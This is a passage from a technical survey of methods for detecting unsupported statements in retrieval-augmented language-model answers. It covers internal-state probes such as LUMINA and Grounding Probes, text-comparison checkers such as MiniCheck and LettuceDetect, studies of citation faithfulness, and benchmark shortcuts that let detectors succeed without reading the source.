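Attention weights also don't show what happens to information after a head picks it up, and Sun and colleagues found that models often lose it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces each token backwards through the layers to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it. Faulty fragments tended to depend more on the model's own earlier text and less on the source. A small language model then judges each fragment alongside the text that contributed most to it.

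This method reached an F1 of 76.6% on Llama-7B's answers in RAGTruth and 81.8% on Llama-13B's, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for an earlier tracing method. Some of the gain may come from the judge, which can compare the fragment directly with the source text. The tracing is slow because it requires a backward calculation through the model for every token.

### LUMINA

*LUMINA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures how much a model uses the source by replacing the source. Like ReDeEP, it scores the model's reliance on the source and on memory separately, but it doesn't require choosing particular heads or layers for each model and dataset.

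For the source score, the software runs the answer through the model twice, once with the real source and once with documents retrieved for another question. At each token, it compares the two sets of next-token probabilities, *P* with the real source and *Q* with the other documents. If the model is using the source, *P* and *Q* should differ. The distance between them is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

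use of source = Σ *P*(*u*)*P*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*) + Σ *Q*(*u*)*Q*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*) − 2 Σ *P*(*u*)*Q*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*)

The sums run over pairs of tokens, limited in practice to the 100 most probable. The function *k* measures how similar two tokens' embeddings are:

*k*(*u*, *v*) = ½ × (1 + cosine similarity)

Swapping one token for a similar one therefore produces a lower score than swapping it for an unrelated one. Suppose the real source raises the probability of "30" from 0.20 to 0.45 and lowers that of "32" from 0.80 to 0.55. With only two tokens, the formula reduces to (0.45 − 0.20)² × (1 − cosine similarity). The score would be 0.063 if the two embeddings had a similarity of 0, but only 0.013 if the similarity were 0.8. This is a drawback for answers about numbers, where the source may determine the answer but change it only from one number to a similar one.

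For the memory score, the software applies the logit lens after every layer and follows the token that the model ends up favouring:

use of memory = Σ *l* × (1 − min(*p* at layer *l* / final *p*, 1)) / Σ (*l* / entropy at layer *l*)

Here *p* is that token's probability, and both sums leave out the last layer. If the token's probability is 0.2 after layer 20 and 0.8 at the end, layer 20 adds 20 × (1 − 0.2/0.8) = 15 to the numerator. A prediction that forms late gets a high score, on the theory that the later layers had to add information from memory. If the model writes a less probable token instead, the software reduces the score in proportion.

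The final error score is half the memory score minus half the source score, averaged over the answer.

The researchers tested whether the two scores measure what their names suggest. As expected, the source score was higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The memory score was higher without documents, and higher for business descriptions than for summaries. All four differences were statistically significant in four models, but with more than 65,000 tokens even small differences would be. The memory score could also rise simply because a question is harder without documents. The score covers everything a layer does, including what attention brings in from the source, so a late prediction may not come from memory.

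*LUMINA* reports these AUROC values, with length-adjusted entropy as the uncertainty measure:

| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
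| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

On RAGTruth, the improvement over ReDeEP was modest for two models and close to zero for the others. The results on HalluRAG, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia, look far better, but they are based on very few errors. The published precision and recall figures imply about 79 answers per model, with only 10 to 20 faulty ones.

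To imitate imperfect retrieval, the researchers removed up to 30% of the sentences from the real source and added up to 30% of them to the replacement documents. Detection worked about as well as before for three models, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.1 for Llama2-13B. Only the detector received the altered documents, so the experiment did not test detection on answers that the models had written from such documents.

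Poor retrieval can cause false alarms in *LUMINA*. When the documents don't answer the question and the model correctly says so, the detector can flag the reply because it makes little use of the source. GPT-5 attributed 24% of a sample of false alarms to poor documents and 32% to mistakes in RAGTruth's labels. Of the errors the detector missed, 64% were in summaries, where one false statement among many grounded ones barely changes the average score.

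The method needs no labelled examples and takes 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per answer. It can also judge answers that another model wrote. Llama2-7B detected Llama3-8B's errors at least about as well as Llama3-8B did. As with *InterpDetect*, this result casts doubt on whether the score measures the writing model's use of memory.

### Where in the model the signal lies

A probe's accuracy depends on which layer and which tokens it uses. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found the strongest signal for one set of questions near the 14th block of Llama-3.1-8B, slightly before the middle of the model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) got better results from the last token of the first sentence than from the last token of the whole answer, because models often state their answer early.

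The classifier can be simple. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that the activations for faulty and sound examples differ mainly along one direction, and detection fell to chance when that direction was removed. A plain logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and did at least as well as 12 more elaborate classifiers. But the examples were matched pairs, and errors in ordinary use may not separate as cleanly.

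*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) measures the distance between a model's activations for the answer and an embedding of the source, giving more weight to directions in which grounded answers rarely vary. The method needs only about 200 labelled examples and adds 0.77 milliseconds. On medical questions it reached an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B, almost the same as GPT-4o acting as judge. However, the evaluation is limited by its artificial errors, which Yu and colleagues created by replacing the source with one that contradicted it. When they instead used sources that were on topic but incomplete, the AUROC on HotpotQA was between about 0.82 and 0.86 for the models they list.

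CH-Wang and colleagues had already found that probes trained on artificial errors are worse at detecting natural ones. A probe trained on news summaries edited to contain errors had an F1 of 86% on other edited summaries but 66% on the model's own errors. A probe trained on the model's own errors had an F1 of 75% on other errors of that kind but 17% on edited summaries.

### Grounding Probes

The model that examines an answer need not be the one that wrote it. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use a separate model, called the observer, in four steps:

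1. The observer processes the source, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without writing anything.
2. The software takes the hidden states from a middle layer, keeps those for the answer's tokens and averages them.
3. It puts the numbers on a common scale and compresses them to 512.
4. A logistic regression turns these into a probability that the answer contains an error.

The average leaves out the source's tokens, but it can still contain information about the source, because attention has already carried some of that information to the answer's positions.

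The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth answers. In their preliminary tests, using the final layer lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, and using the best single token lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. Compression prevented the probe from memorising its training examples. Without compression, the probe on the largest observer scored almost 1 in training but only 0.80 on new answers. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked just as well.

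These are the results on the 2,700 test answers. For the third column, the researchers asked the same observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

| Observer | AUROC of the probe | AUROC when asked outright | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.661 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | between 0.661 and 0.728 | 119 ms |
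| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.418 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.728 | 198 ms |

The gap is at least 0.166 for every observer, so the activations contain information that the observer's reply does not convey. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the observers got one untested prompt with no examples. Llama's score is worse than guessing, which suggests the prompt suited it badly. In the tests by Parchiev and colleagues, a small Qwen model became a good judge after training, so part of the gap here is probably due to the difference in training.

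Rathmayr and colleagues then averaged the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported spans by reading the text. LettuceDetect scored 0.864 alone, and the combination scored 0.924 with the 14B observer and 0.915 with the smallest one. The two methods complement each other most on summaries, where the probe scored 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746. Running both at once on separate processors took about a third longer than running the slower one alone.

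All these figures pool answers from six models with very different error rates. A detector can raise its pooled score by recognising which kind of answer it has, as Dubanowska and colleagues showed for ReDeEP. Calculating AUROC separately for each model and averaging the results gives 0.857 for the probe and 0.896 for the combination. These averages are fairer estimates of how well the method distinguishes a single model's good answers from its bad ones. Answer length explains little of the remaining performance, since the pooled score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the researchers compared answers of similar length. A stricter test would hide the source and check whether the probe's performance falls.

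Labels also improved detection for each writing model. On RAGTruth, the probe, which uses labels, outscored *LUMINA*, which doesn't, by 0.842 to 0.765 for Llama-2-7B, 0.916 to 0.857 for Llama-2-13B and 0.886 to 0.769 for Mistral-7B. Rathmayr and colleagues claim no improvement in accuracy over *LUMINA*, but they seem to have mistaken its 0.857 for a result on GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

One probe worked for all six writing models, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered the probe's score by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the probe's performance on current models' answers is less certain. Setting a threshold for flagging errors is harder than ranking text by how likely it is to be wrong. At the default threshold, the F1 was 76% overall but only about 40% for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which made few errors.

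### Checking long answers token by token

Averaging over the whole answer works better for short replies than for long ones, because a five-token error makes up 5% of a 100-token answer but only 0.5% of a 1,000-token one. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in long reasoning, where each new step has less effect on the running total.

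Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead use a probe to score each token as the model writes it. They look for invented entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers. Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002", so the training rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token of an invented entity.

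On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers, reached 0.90. Token entropy and an adapted form of semantic entropy both reached 0.71. The adapters also change the model that writes the answer, but a penalty on such changes kept them very small. Training on short answers instead of long ones lowered the AUROC by about 0.10.

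With a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In a batch of answers with 1,000 entities, 50 of them invented, it would catch about 36 of the invented entities and wrongly flag about 95 correct ones. Labelling errors also limit what the probe can learn. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

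These probes detect statements that are false according to the web, rather than statements the source does not support. Obeso and colleagues say their method does not explicitly target contradictions of a supplied document. It is also less suited to errors that combine real items incorrectly, as in the ultrasound answer.

The probes of CH-Wang and colleagues are the closest equivalent for answers based on a source, because they also score each token as the model writes it. Their span-level F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, was 55% on news summaries, 81% on conversations and 56% on restaurant descriptions. An expert annotator scored 40%, 84% and 56% on the same three tasks, so part of the difficulty is deciding exactly which words are wrong.

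Finding the first wrong word is harder still. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that in RAGTruth, a word is wrong 90.2% of the time when the word before it is wrong, but only 0.6% of the time when the word before it is correct. A detector can therefore score well by continuing to flag words after it has flagged one, even if it is bad at finding where an error begins.

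Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find where errors begin. In Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions, only 57 of 11,914 test tokens began an error. The best classifier found 21% of them, and 41% of its alarms were right, but it also used later words, which a live system would not have. A simpler classifier without later words found 26%, but only 19% of its alarms were right. Activations from a second model, even a smaller one, could locate the start of an error as well as or better than those from the model that wrote the answer.

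### What each method requires

Access is often the deciding factor, because companies that sell models through an online service seldom reveal activations.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled examples | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens (Chuang and colleagues) | Attention weights of an open model | 1,000 to 2,000 | During writing |
| *LUMINA* | Predictions and hidden states of an open model | None | After writing, as tested |
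| Distance to the source (Yu and colleagues) | Hidden states of the writing model | About 200 | At the end of the answer |
| Grounding Probes (Rathmayr and colleagues) | Hidden states of any open observer | 15,090 | After writing |
| Entity probes (Obeso and colleagues) | Hidden states of an open model | 2,000 to 25,000 | During writing |
| Text-only detector (Itkin) | Only the source and the answer | RAGTruth's training set | After writing |

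An observer can check answers from a closed model, but it has to process the source and the answer in a separate pass, which takes extra computation. Obeso and colleagues found that entity probes lost little accuracy when they judged another model's answers, with AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal value.

Detecting errors may not require access to the model's internals once the answer is complete. Itkin's detector uses word overlap with the source, an entailment model's judgments and word probabilities from a small outside model. A recurrent network then processes each word together with its neighbours, and the detector reached a word-level AUROC of 0.840 on RAGTruth. Itkin's reconstruction of Lookback Lens, which used attention from a stand-in model, scored 0.73 on answers from open models. Feeding its attention ratios into the same kind of recurrent network raised the score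 to 0.838, so most of the difference came from using neighbouring words.

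## Detecting errors by comparing the answer with the source

A grounding error is a mismatch between an answer and its source. A detector can look for that mismatch directly by comparing the two texts, without using the model's confidence or internal states. It can therefore catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, and it works with closed models.

The main weakness of this method is that the program making the comparison, usually another language model, can also misread a passage. But it only has to decide whether a passage supports a given statement, which is a narrower task than writing an answer, and developers can train a model for that task alone.

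### Checking a short answer step by step

Suppose the source recommends drinking water before an ultrasound, and the answer is: "Drink plenty of water first. Schedule the appointment between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures." A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims. Here there are two: that the patient should drink plenty of water first, and that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks.
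2. It finds the passage most relevant to each claim.
3. It estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Suppose the results are 0.96 for the water and 0.10 for the weeks.
4. It combines the results. The average is 0.53, which looks borderline, but the lowest score, 0.10, clearly points to an error.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can hide an error. A program might split the sentence about the appointment into "The appointment should be between 20 and 32 weeks" and "The appointment should give the best pictures". The passage recommends those weeks, and nothing in it contradicts the second claim. The mistake was connecting that range with the word "best", and neither claim includes that connection.

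A claim extracted from an accurate sentence can also look false if it loses context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of John Smith, who argues for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim leaves out the podcast and its subject, a checker might find evidence that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim.

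Splitting claims too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models often accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each part comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Otherwise it can make no difference or do harm. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the parts but tests the evidence against the full claim.

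Finding the right passage is difficult when the evidence is spread out. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of an interview summary stating that airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. A checker has to combine remarks by two speakers to detect the error. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) found that the MiniCheck model performed worse when the source was split up. Its AUROC on RAGTruth sentences was 0.792 when it compared each one with separate chunks of the source, and 0.831 when it had the whole source.

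The entailment step may also require arithmetic. If the source says revenue was $40 million one year and $50 million the next, it entails that revenue rose by 25%. That percentage doesn't appear in the source, so a checker that relies on matching would reject the claim.

Averaging the claims' scores can hide one bad claim among many good ones, whereas using the worst score produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, using the worst score will flag about 45% of sound answers with 30 claims. Bouke nevertheless got better results with the worst score. Scoring each RAGTruth answer by its most suspicious sentence instead of by the average across its sentences raised the tested detector's AUROC from 0.736 to 0.814.

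### Verifiers that check a sentence at a time

Checking every claim separately requires a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 entailment tests per biography.

The MiniCheck model checks a whole sentence against a document in one pass and gives one score for how well the document supports it. Getting the model to check every fact in the sentence is difficult, so the researchers built training examples for this purpose. They had GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, then wrote a document that included all of these sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The model therefore could not succeed by checking only whether the claim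 and the document were about the same topic.

The final training set had about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. On a benchmark that combines ten sets of human-labelled claims, the 770-million-parameter version was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. Splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them proved unnecessary. The method assumes that one document is enough to support each claim and that each sentence makes sense on its own, so a sentence such as "He moved there in 1950" needs rewriting first.

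### Detectors that mark the faulty words

Most of the text-only detectors that *RAGognizer* (2026) compares give one score for the whole answer. LettuceDetect instead labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, so a user can see which words to check. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes LettuceDetect as a classifier trained on RAGTruth and extends it to Danish and Icelandic.

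In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) present a successor based on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. It writes out each unsupported phrase and labels it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or an invented reference. To train it on more than ordinary prose, they took correct answers about code, software output, scientific papers and web documents and had a language model change a small part of each. A program inserted the changes, so the training labels mark exactly which characters are wrong. In one example, only the name of a non-existent function is marked within otherwise correct code.

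On RAGTruth, the new detector's F1 for identifying faulty answers was 81.8%, compared with 79.2% for the older LettuceDetect. The difference was much larger for code, where the F1 for marking the faulty characters was 60.2%, compared with 17.2% for the older version and at most 21.6% for two large language models without special training. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had 100% recall and 50% precision on code answers, about half of which were faulty, so it must have flagged nearly every answer.

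The untrained models often marked correct new code as unsupported because it did not appear in the source. A bug fix is necessarily new, so the checker has to test whether it follows from the request and the existing code. Some of the new detector's lead, though, probably comes from training on the same kinds of planted errors that were in the test. Its character-level F1 was 86.6% on software documentation with planted errors but only 57.4% on RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally. Even RAGTruth's human annotators often disagreed about which words were wrong.

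*ToolHACE* (2026) tests detectors on answers written from the output of software tools. It also found that token-level classifiers did best, both at marking errors and at flagging the answers that contain them.

### Judges and altered claims

A language-model judge receives the source, the answer and an instruction to look for unsupported statements. It can return a verdict, an explanation or a list of faulty phrases. If the service provides probabilities, the probability of the word "yes" can serve as a score. A general model can act as the judge without extra training, or developers can fine-tune it on labelled answers. Judges sometimes disagree, and small changes to the prompt can affect their verdicts.

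Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, try to make a judge's verdicts more reliable by changing the claim and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. A language model writes several versions of each claim with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning. A judge then compares every version with the source. If the source supports the claim, the judge should accept the rewordings and reject the opposites. The penalties are:

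| Verdict | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 0 |

A claim's score is its average penalty, and the answer's score is the highest score among its claims. In one example, a chatbot states that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, although the source warns against it in the third trimester. The judge should reject rewordings of this claim and accept its opposites, and Sok and colleagues give the claim a score of 0.92.

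The scheme is better suited to detecting claims that contradict the source than claims that add to it. If the source never mentions a claim, the judge should be unsure about every version, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. Because 0.5 is also the threshold for flagging an answer, additions, the most common kind of grounding error in RAGTruth, would be borderline cases.

The evidence for MetaRAG is thin. The researchers tested 26 configurations on 67 answers from a company chatbot, 31 of them faulty. The best configuration averaged an F1 of 94% over five runs, but they chose it using the same 67 answers. They do not report how well a judge would do with the original claims alone, so it is unclear whether altering the claims helped.

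### Checking names and numbers

Entity checks concentrate on the details that readers are most likely to rely on. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* extracts names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and finds the best matching passage for each. It then measures whether the wording matches, whether the meanings are similar and whether the numbers agree:

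number agreement = count of numbers in both texts / count of numbers in either text

This measure does not detect the ultrasound error. The passage contains 20, 24, 30 and 32. The wrong range, "20 to 32", and the correct range, "24 to 30", each share two of those four numbers, so both score 0.5. A calculated figure such as the 25% rise in revenue would score 0 even though it is correct.

The method also repeats the measurements after small changes, such as removing punctuation or the best matching passage. If support disappears, the method treats it as a likely coincidence. This could penalise a fact that the source states only once, because removing that passage removes all its support.

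These scores serve mainly to train a language model to mark unsupported entities. The trained detectors had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 on RAGTruth, depending on the model. These results therefore do not show how well the entity scores would work alone.

### Measuring how much a sentence depends on the source

Bouke's method compares the answer with the source without asking any model for a verdict. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, calculates the probability of each token with and without the source. For each sentence, the method averages the difference:

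gap = average of [ln *p*(token with source) − ln *p*(token without source)]

A supported sentence should become more probable when the source is present, so a low gap suggests an error. In the earlier invented example, the source raised the probability of "30" from 0.20 to 0.45, which contributes ln(0.45/0.20), or 0.81. It lowered the probability of "32" from 0.80 to 0.55, which contributes −0.37. The gap would therefore be higher for the correct number, even though the model still gave the wrong one a higher probability. Context-aware decoding uses the same contrast to choose words.

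The method has three predictable weaknesses:

- A true and well-known fact may get a low gap because the model would have predicted it anyway.
- An invented sentence on the same topic as the source may get a high gap because the source makes its vocabulary more likely.
- Like ARC-JSD, the method can overlook evidence that appears in two places when it removes passages one at a time to find the one that supports a sentence.

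Despite the last weakness, three annotators judged that the passage it found at least partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of 120 cases and fully supported it in 58%.

Bouke compared the gap with other methods on identical sentences. A model with 14 billion parameters calculated the gap, and another of the same size served as the judge. These are the AUROC values:

| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
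|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Untrained judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap needed the least computation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about one forty-seventh of the judge's, and still reached 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and needed only about 1.7 times as much computation as this version, so the gap's main advantage over MiniCheck is that it needs no labelled training data.

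### A comparison on the same answers

Most of these figures come from different tests, so it is risky to rank the methods by them. Parchiev and colleagues provide a common yardstick by running several kinds of detector on RAGTruth with their SIRIN toolkit, scoring the three tasks separately. These are the AUROC values:

| Detector | Questions | News summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
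| Qwen3-4B as judge, after training | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, without training | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Best probe for each task | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| DeBERTa-v3, after training | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| ModernBERT, after training | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, without training | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |

Training made the largest difference. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.14 to 0.28, enough to overtake GPT-5.4-mini on every task. Some of that lead may come from Qwen3-4B learning the annotators' conventions, such as how to treat a blank field in a business record. GPT-5.4-mini had no examples to learn them from.

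The trained judge also beat the probes by 0.055 to 0.090. The comparison is fairly well matched, because the probes used activations from the same Qwen model and were trained on the same labels. However, training the judge changed the model itself, while the probes used activations from the unchanged model. The probes also weren't given the activations of the models that wrote the answers.

Comparing the answer with the source is not enough to detect errors reliably. The much smaller models DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT were also trained and given both texts, but they did worse than the best probe on every task and little better than guessing on news summaries. LettuceDetect, which also uses ModernBERT, did better on summaries in the tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, perhaps because it learns from labels for individual words.

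Scoring each task separately addresses Dubanowska and colleagues' objection that a detector can succeed by recognising the task. However, each column still mixes answers from six models with very different error rates. F1 also depends heavily on the base rate of errors. The trained judge's AUROC was nearly the same for questions and business descriptions, but its F1 was 71.4% for questions and 91.0% for business descriptions, where errors are far more common.

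### Whether a citation shows where a claim came from

Many RAG systems add a citation to each sentence, so a checker can compare the sentence with the cited passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. A model could write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

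Such a sentence is grounded, so a checker that compares texts should accept it. But the citation misleads readers about how the model reached its answer, and the model might not have followed the passage if its memory had been wrong.

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues asked Cohere's Command R+ model to answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words of a cited statement into another passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had previously identified that passage as relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random.

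Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

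This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on RAGTruth. The much higher figure for Command R+ may reflect the different model, but Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared. The control also revealed a problem with passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited these 79% to 90% of the time when they contained the copied words, but 100% of the time without them, because the researchers had selected passages that were already cited. Wallat and colleagues reported a figure of 55% for such passages without a control of this kind.

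Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. But a citation that moves does not prove the original was unfaithful. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and used the wording only to decide which passage to cite.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a claim came from the source. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it must have used its memory. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% when the new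 date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of claims made from memory had a citation, about the same share as for other claims. Entailment models could not distinguish the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.55. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with the answers they give from memory.

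That explanation makes sense for ordinary documents but not for this test, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. The claims from memory therefore contradicted their sources, and a good checker should have caught them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the entailment model instead gave these claims a higher average score (0.33) than claims that followed the passage (0.21). The result is better evidence that small entailment models miss altered dates than that comparing texts cannot work.

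The best way to identify claims made from memory was to compare the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, which had an average AUROC of 0.79. However, this mainly measures whether the model can produce the original value from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. At best, 45% of the flagged claims actually came from memory.

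van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see how it decides whether to cite. They gave it a question such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs. Changing the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model's representation of the answer itself had less influence. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and runs alongside the writing of the answer. But their irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts of the same form, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. Documents about the right country that lacked the answer would have been a harder test.

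## Whether detectors measure grounding and hold up in use

A detector can do well on a benchmark without checking whether the source supports the answer. If the benchmark's faulty answers are longer than its sound ones or written in a different style, a classifier can learn that difference and ignore the source. It would then fail in a product where faulty and sound answers look alike.

### Hiding the source from the detector

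*Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (Magata and Shimomura, ICML 2026) tested whether probes take this shortcut. The audit gave a language model ready-made answers, some grounded and some faulty, and trained probes on the model's internal activity. The model received the answer alone, with the question, or with both the question and the source. Nobody can tell whether a source supports a claim without seeing the source, so a probe that measures grounding should do little better than guessing on the first two inputs.

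One of the tests used PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents. With all three texts, a probe that tracks how the hidden states change reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.97. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score the base rate.

A high AUPRC can mean little when most answers are faulty. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that interpret medical images, one detector had an AUPRC of 0.73 although its AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing. Since 76.5% of the answers were faulty, flagging answers at random would have given an AUPRC of about 0.77.

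Magata and Shimomura therefore measured how far each score rose above the baseline. When the probe saw only the answer, it achieved 80.6% of the rise it achieved with all the texts. PHANTOM pairs each faulty answer with a sound one, so the baseline should be about 0.5. In that case, the probe scored roughly 0.88 from the answer alone, and adding the source and question raised its score by only about 0.09. The probe made some use of the source and question, but most of its success came from the answer's wording.

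The result was more extreme when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the faulty answers from each source, question and correct answer. The answer alone then did almost as well as all three texts together. On TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly. Controls that shuffled the labels or replaced each answer with a hash, a meaningless code, indicate that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a simple leak in the software.

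### Traces of how the errors were made

To build a benchmark cheaply, researchers often take a question with a correct answer and prompt a language model to write a false one. The correct answer may be just a figure copied from the document, while the model tends to elaborate to make the false answer convincing, so the two differ in more than accuracy.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of answers in PHANTOM and found that the faulty ones averaged 76.5 words and the sound ones 35.0. Every faulty answer had at least 28 words, while at least half of the sound answers had fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the faulty answers, and at least two-thirds of its flags would be right.

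Even a detector that consults the source can learn a quirk of the dataset. In half of PHANTOM's faulty answers, between 24% and 45% of the three-word sequences came from the document. Sound answers were more often at the extremes, with over 90% in a quarter of them and 15% or less in another quarter. A classifier could learn that middling overlap means an error, which is unlikely to be true in other datasets.

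*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a similar problem in other benchmarks. In four of the six sets it examined, the model's input contains prewritten correct and false answers. On HaluEval, a popular set in which ChatGPT wrote the answers, a control that compares only wording, not a model's internal activity, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its answers freely, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

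Detectors can also use the question to predict errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (ICLR 2026) argues that some reported performance comes from recognising which questions tend to produce errors, and that this does not carry over to new subjects. Dubanowska and colleagues' rule for RAGTruth, which flags every business description and nothing else, uses the same kind of shortcut.

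Shortcuts are a problem even when they raise a detector's score, because the same answer can be grounded in one source but not in another. The ultrasound answer is faulty only because its passage gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. If the passage had given 20 to 32, the same answer would have been grounded. A classifier that looks only at the answer must rate it the same in both cases.

### Which detectors have faced such a control

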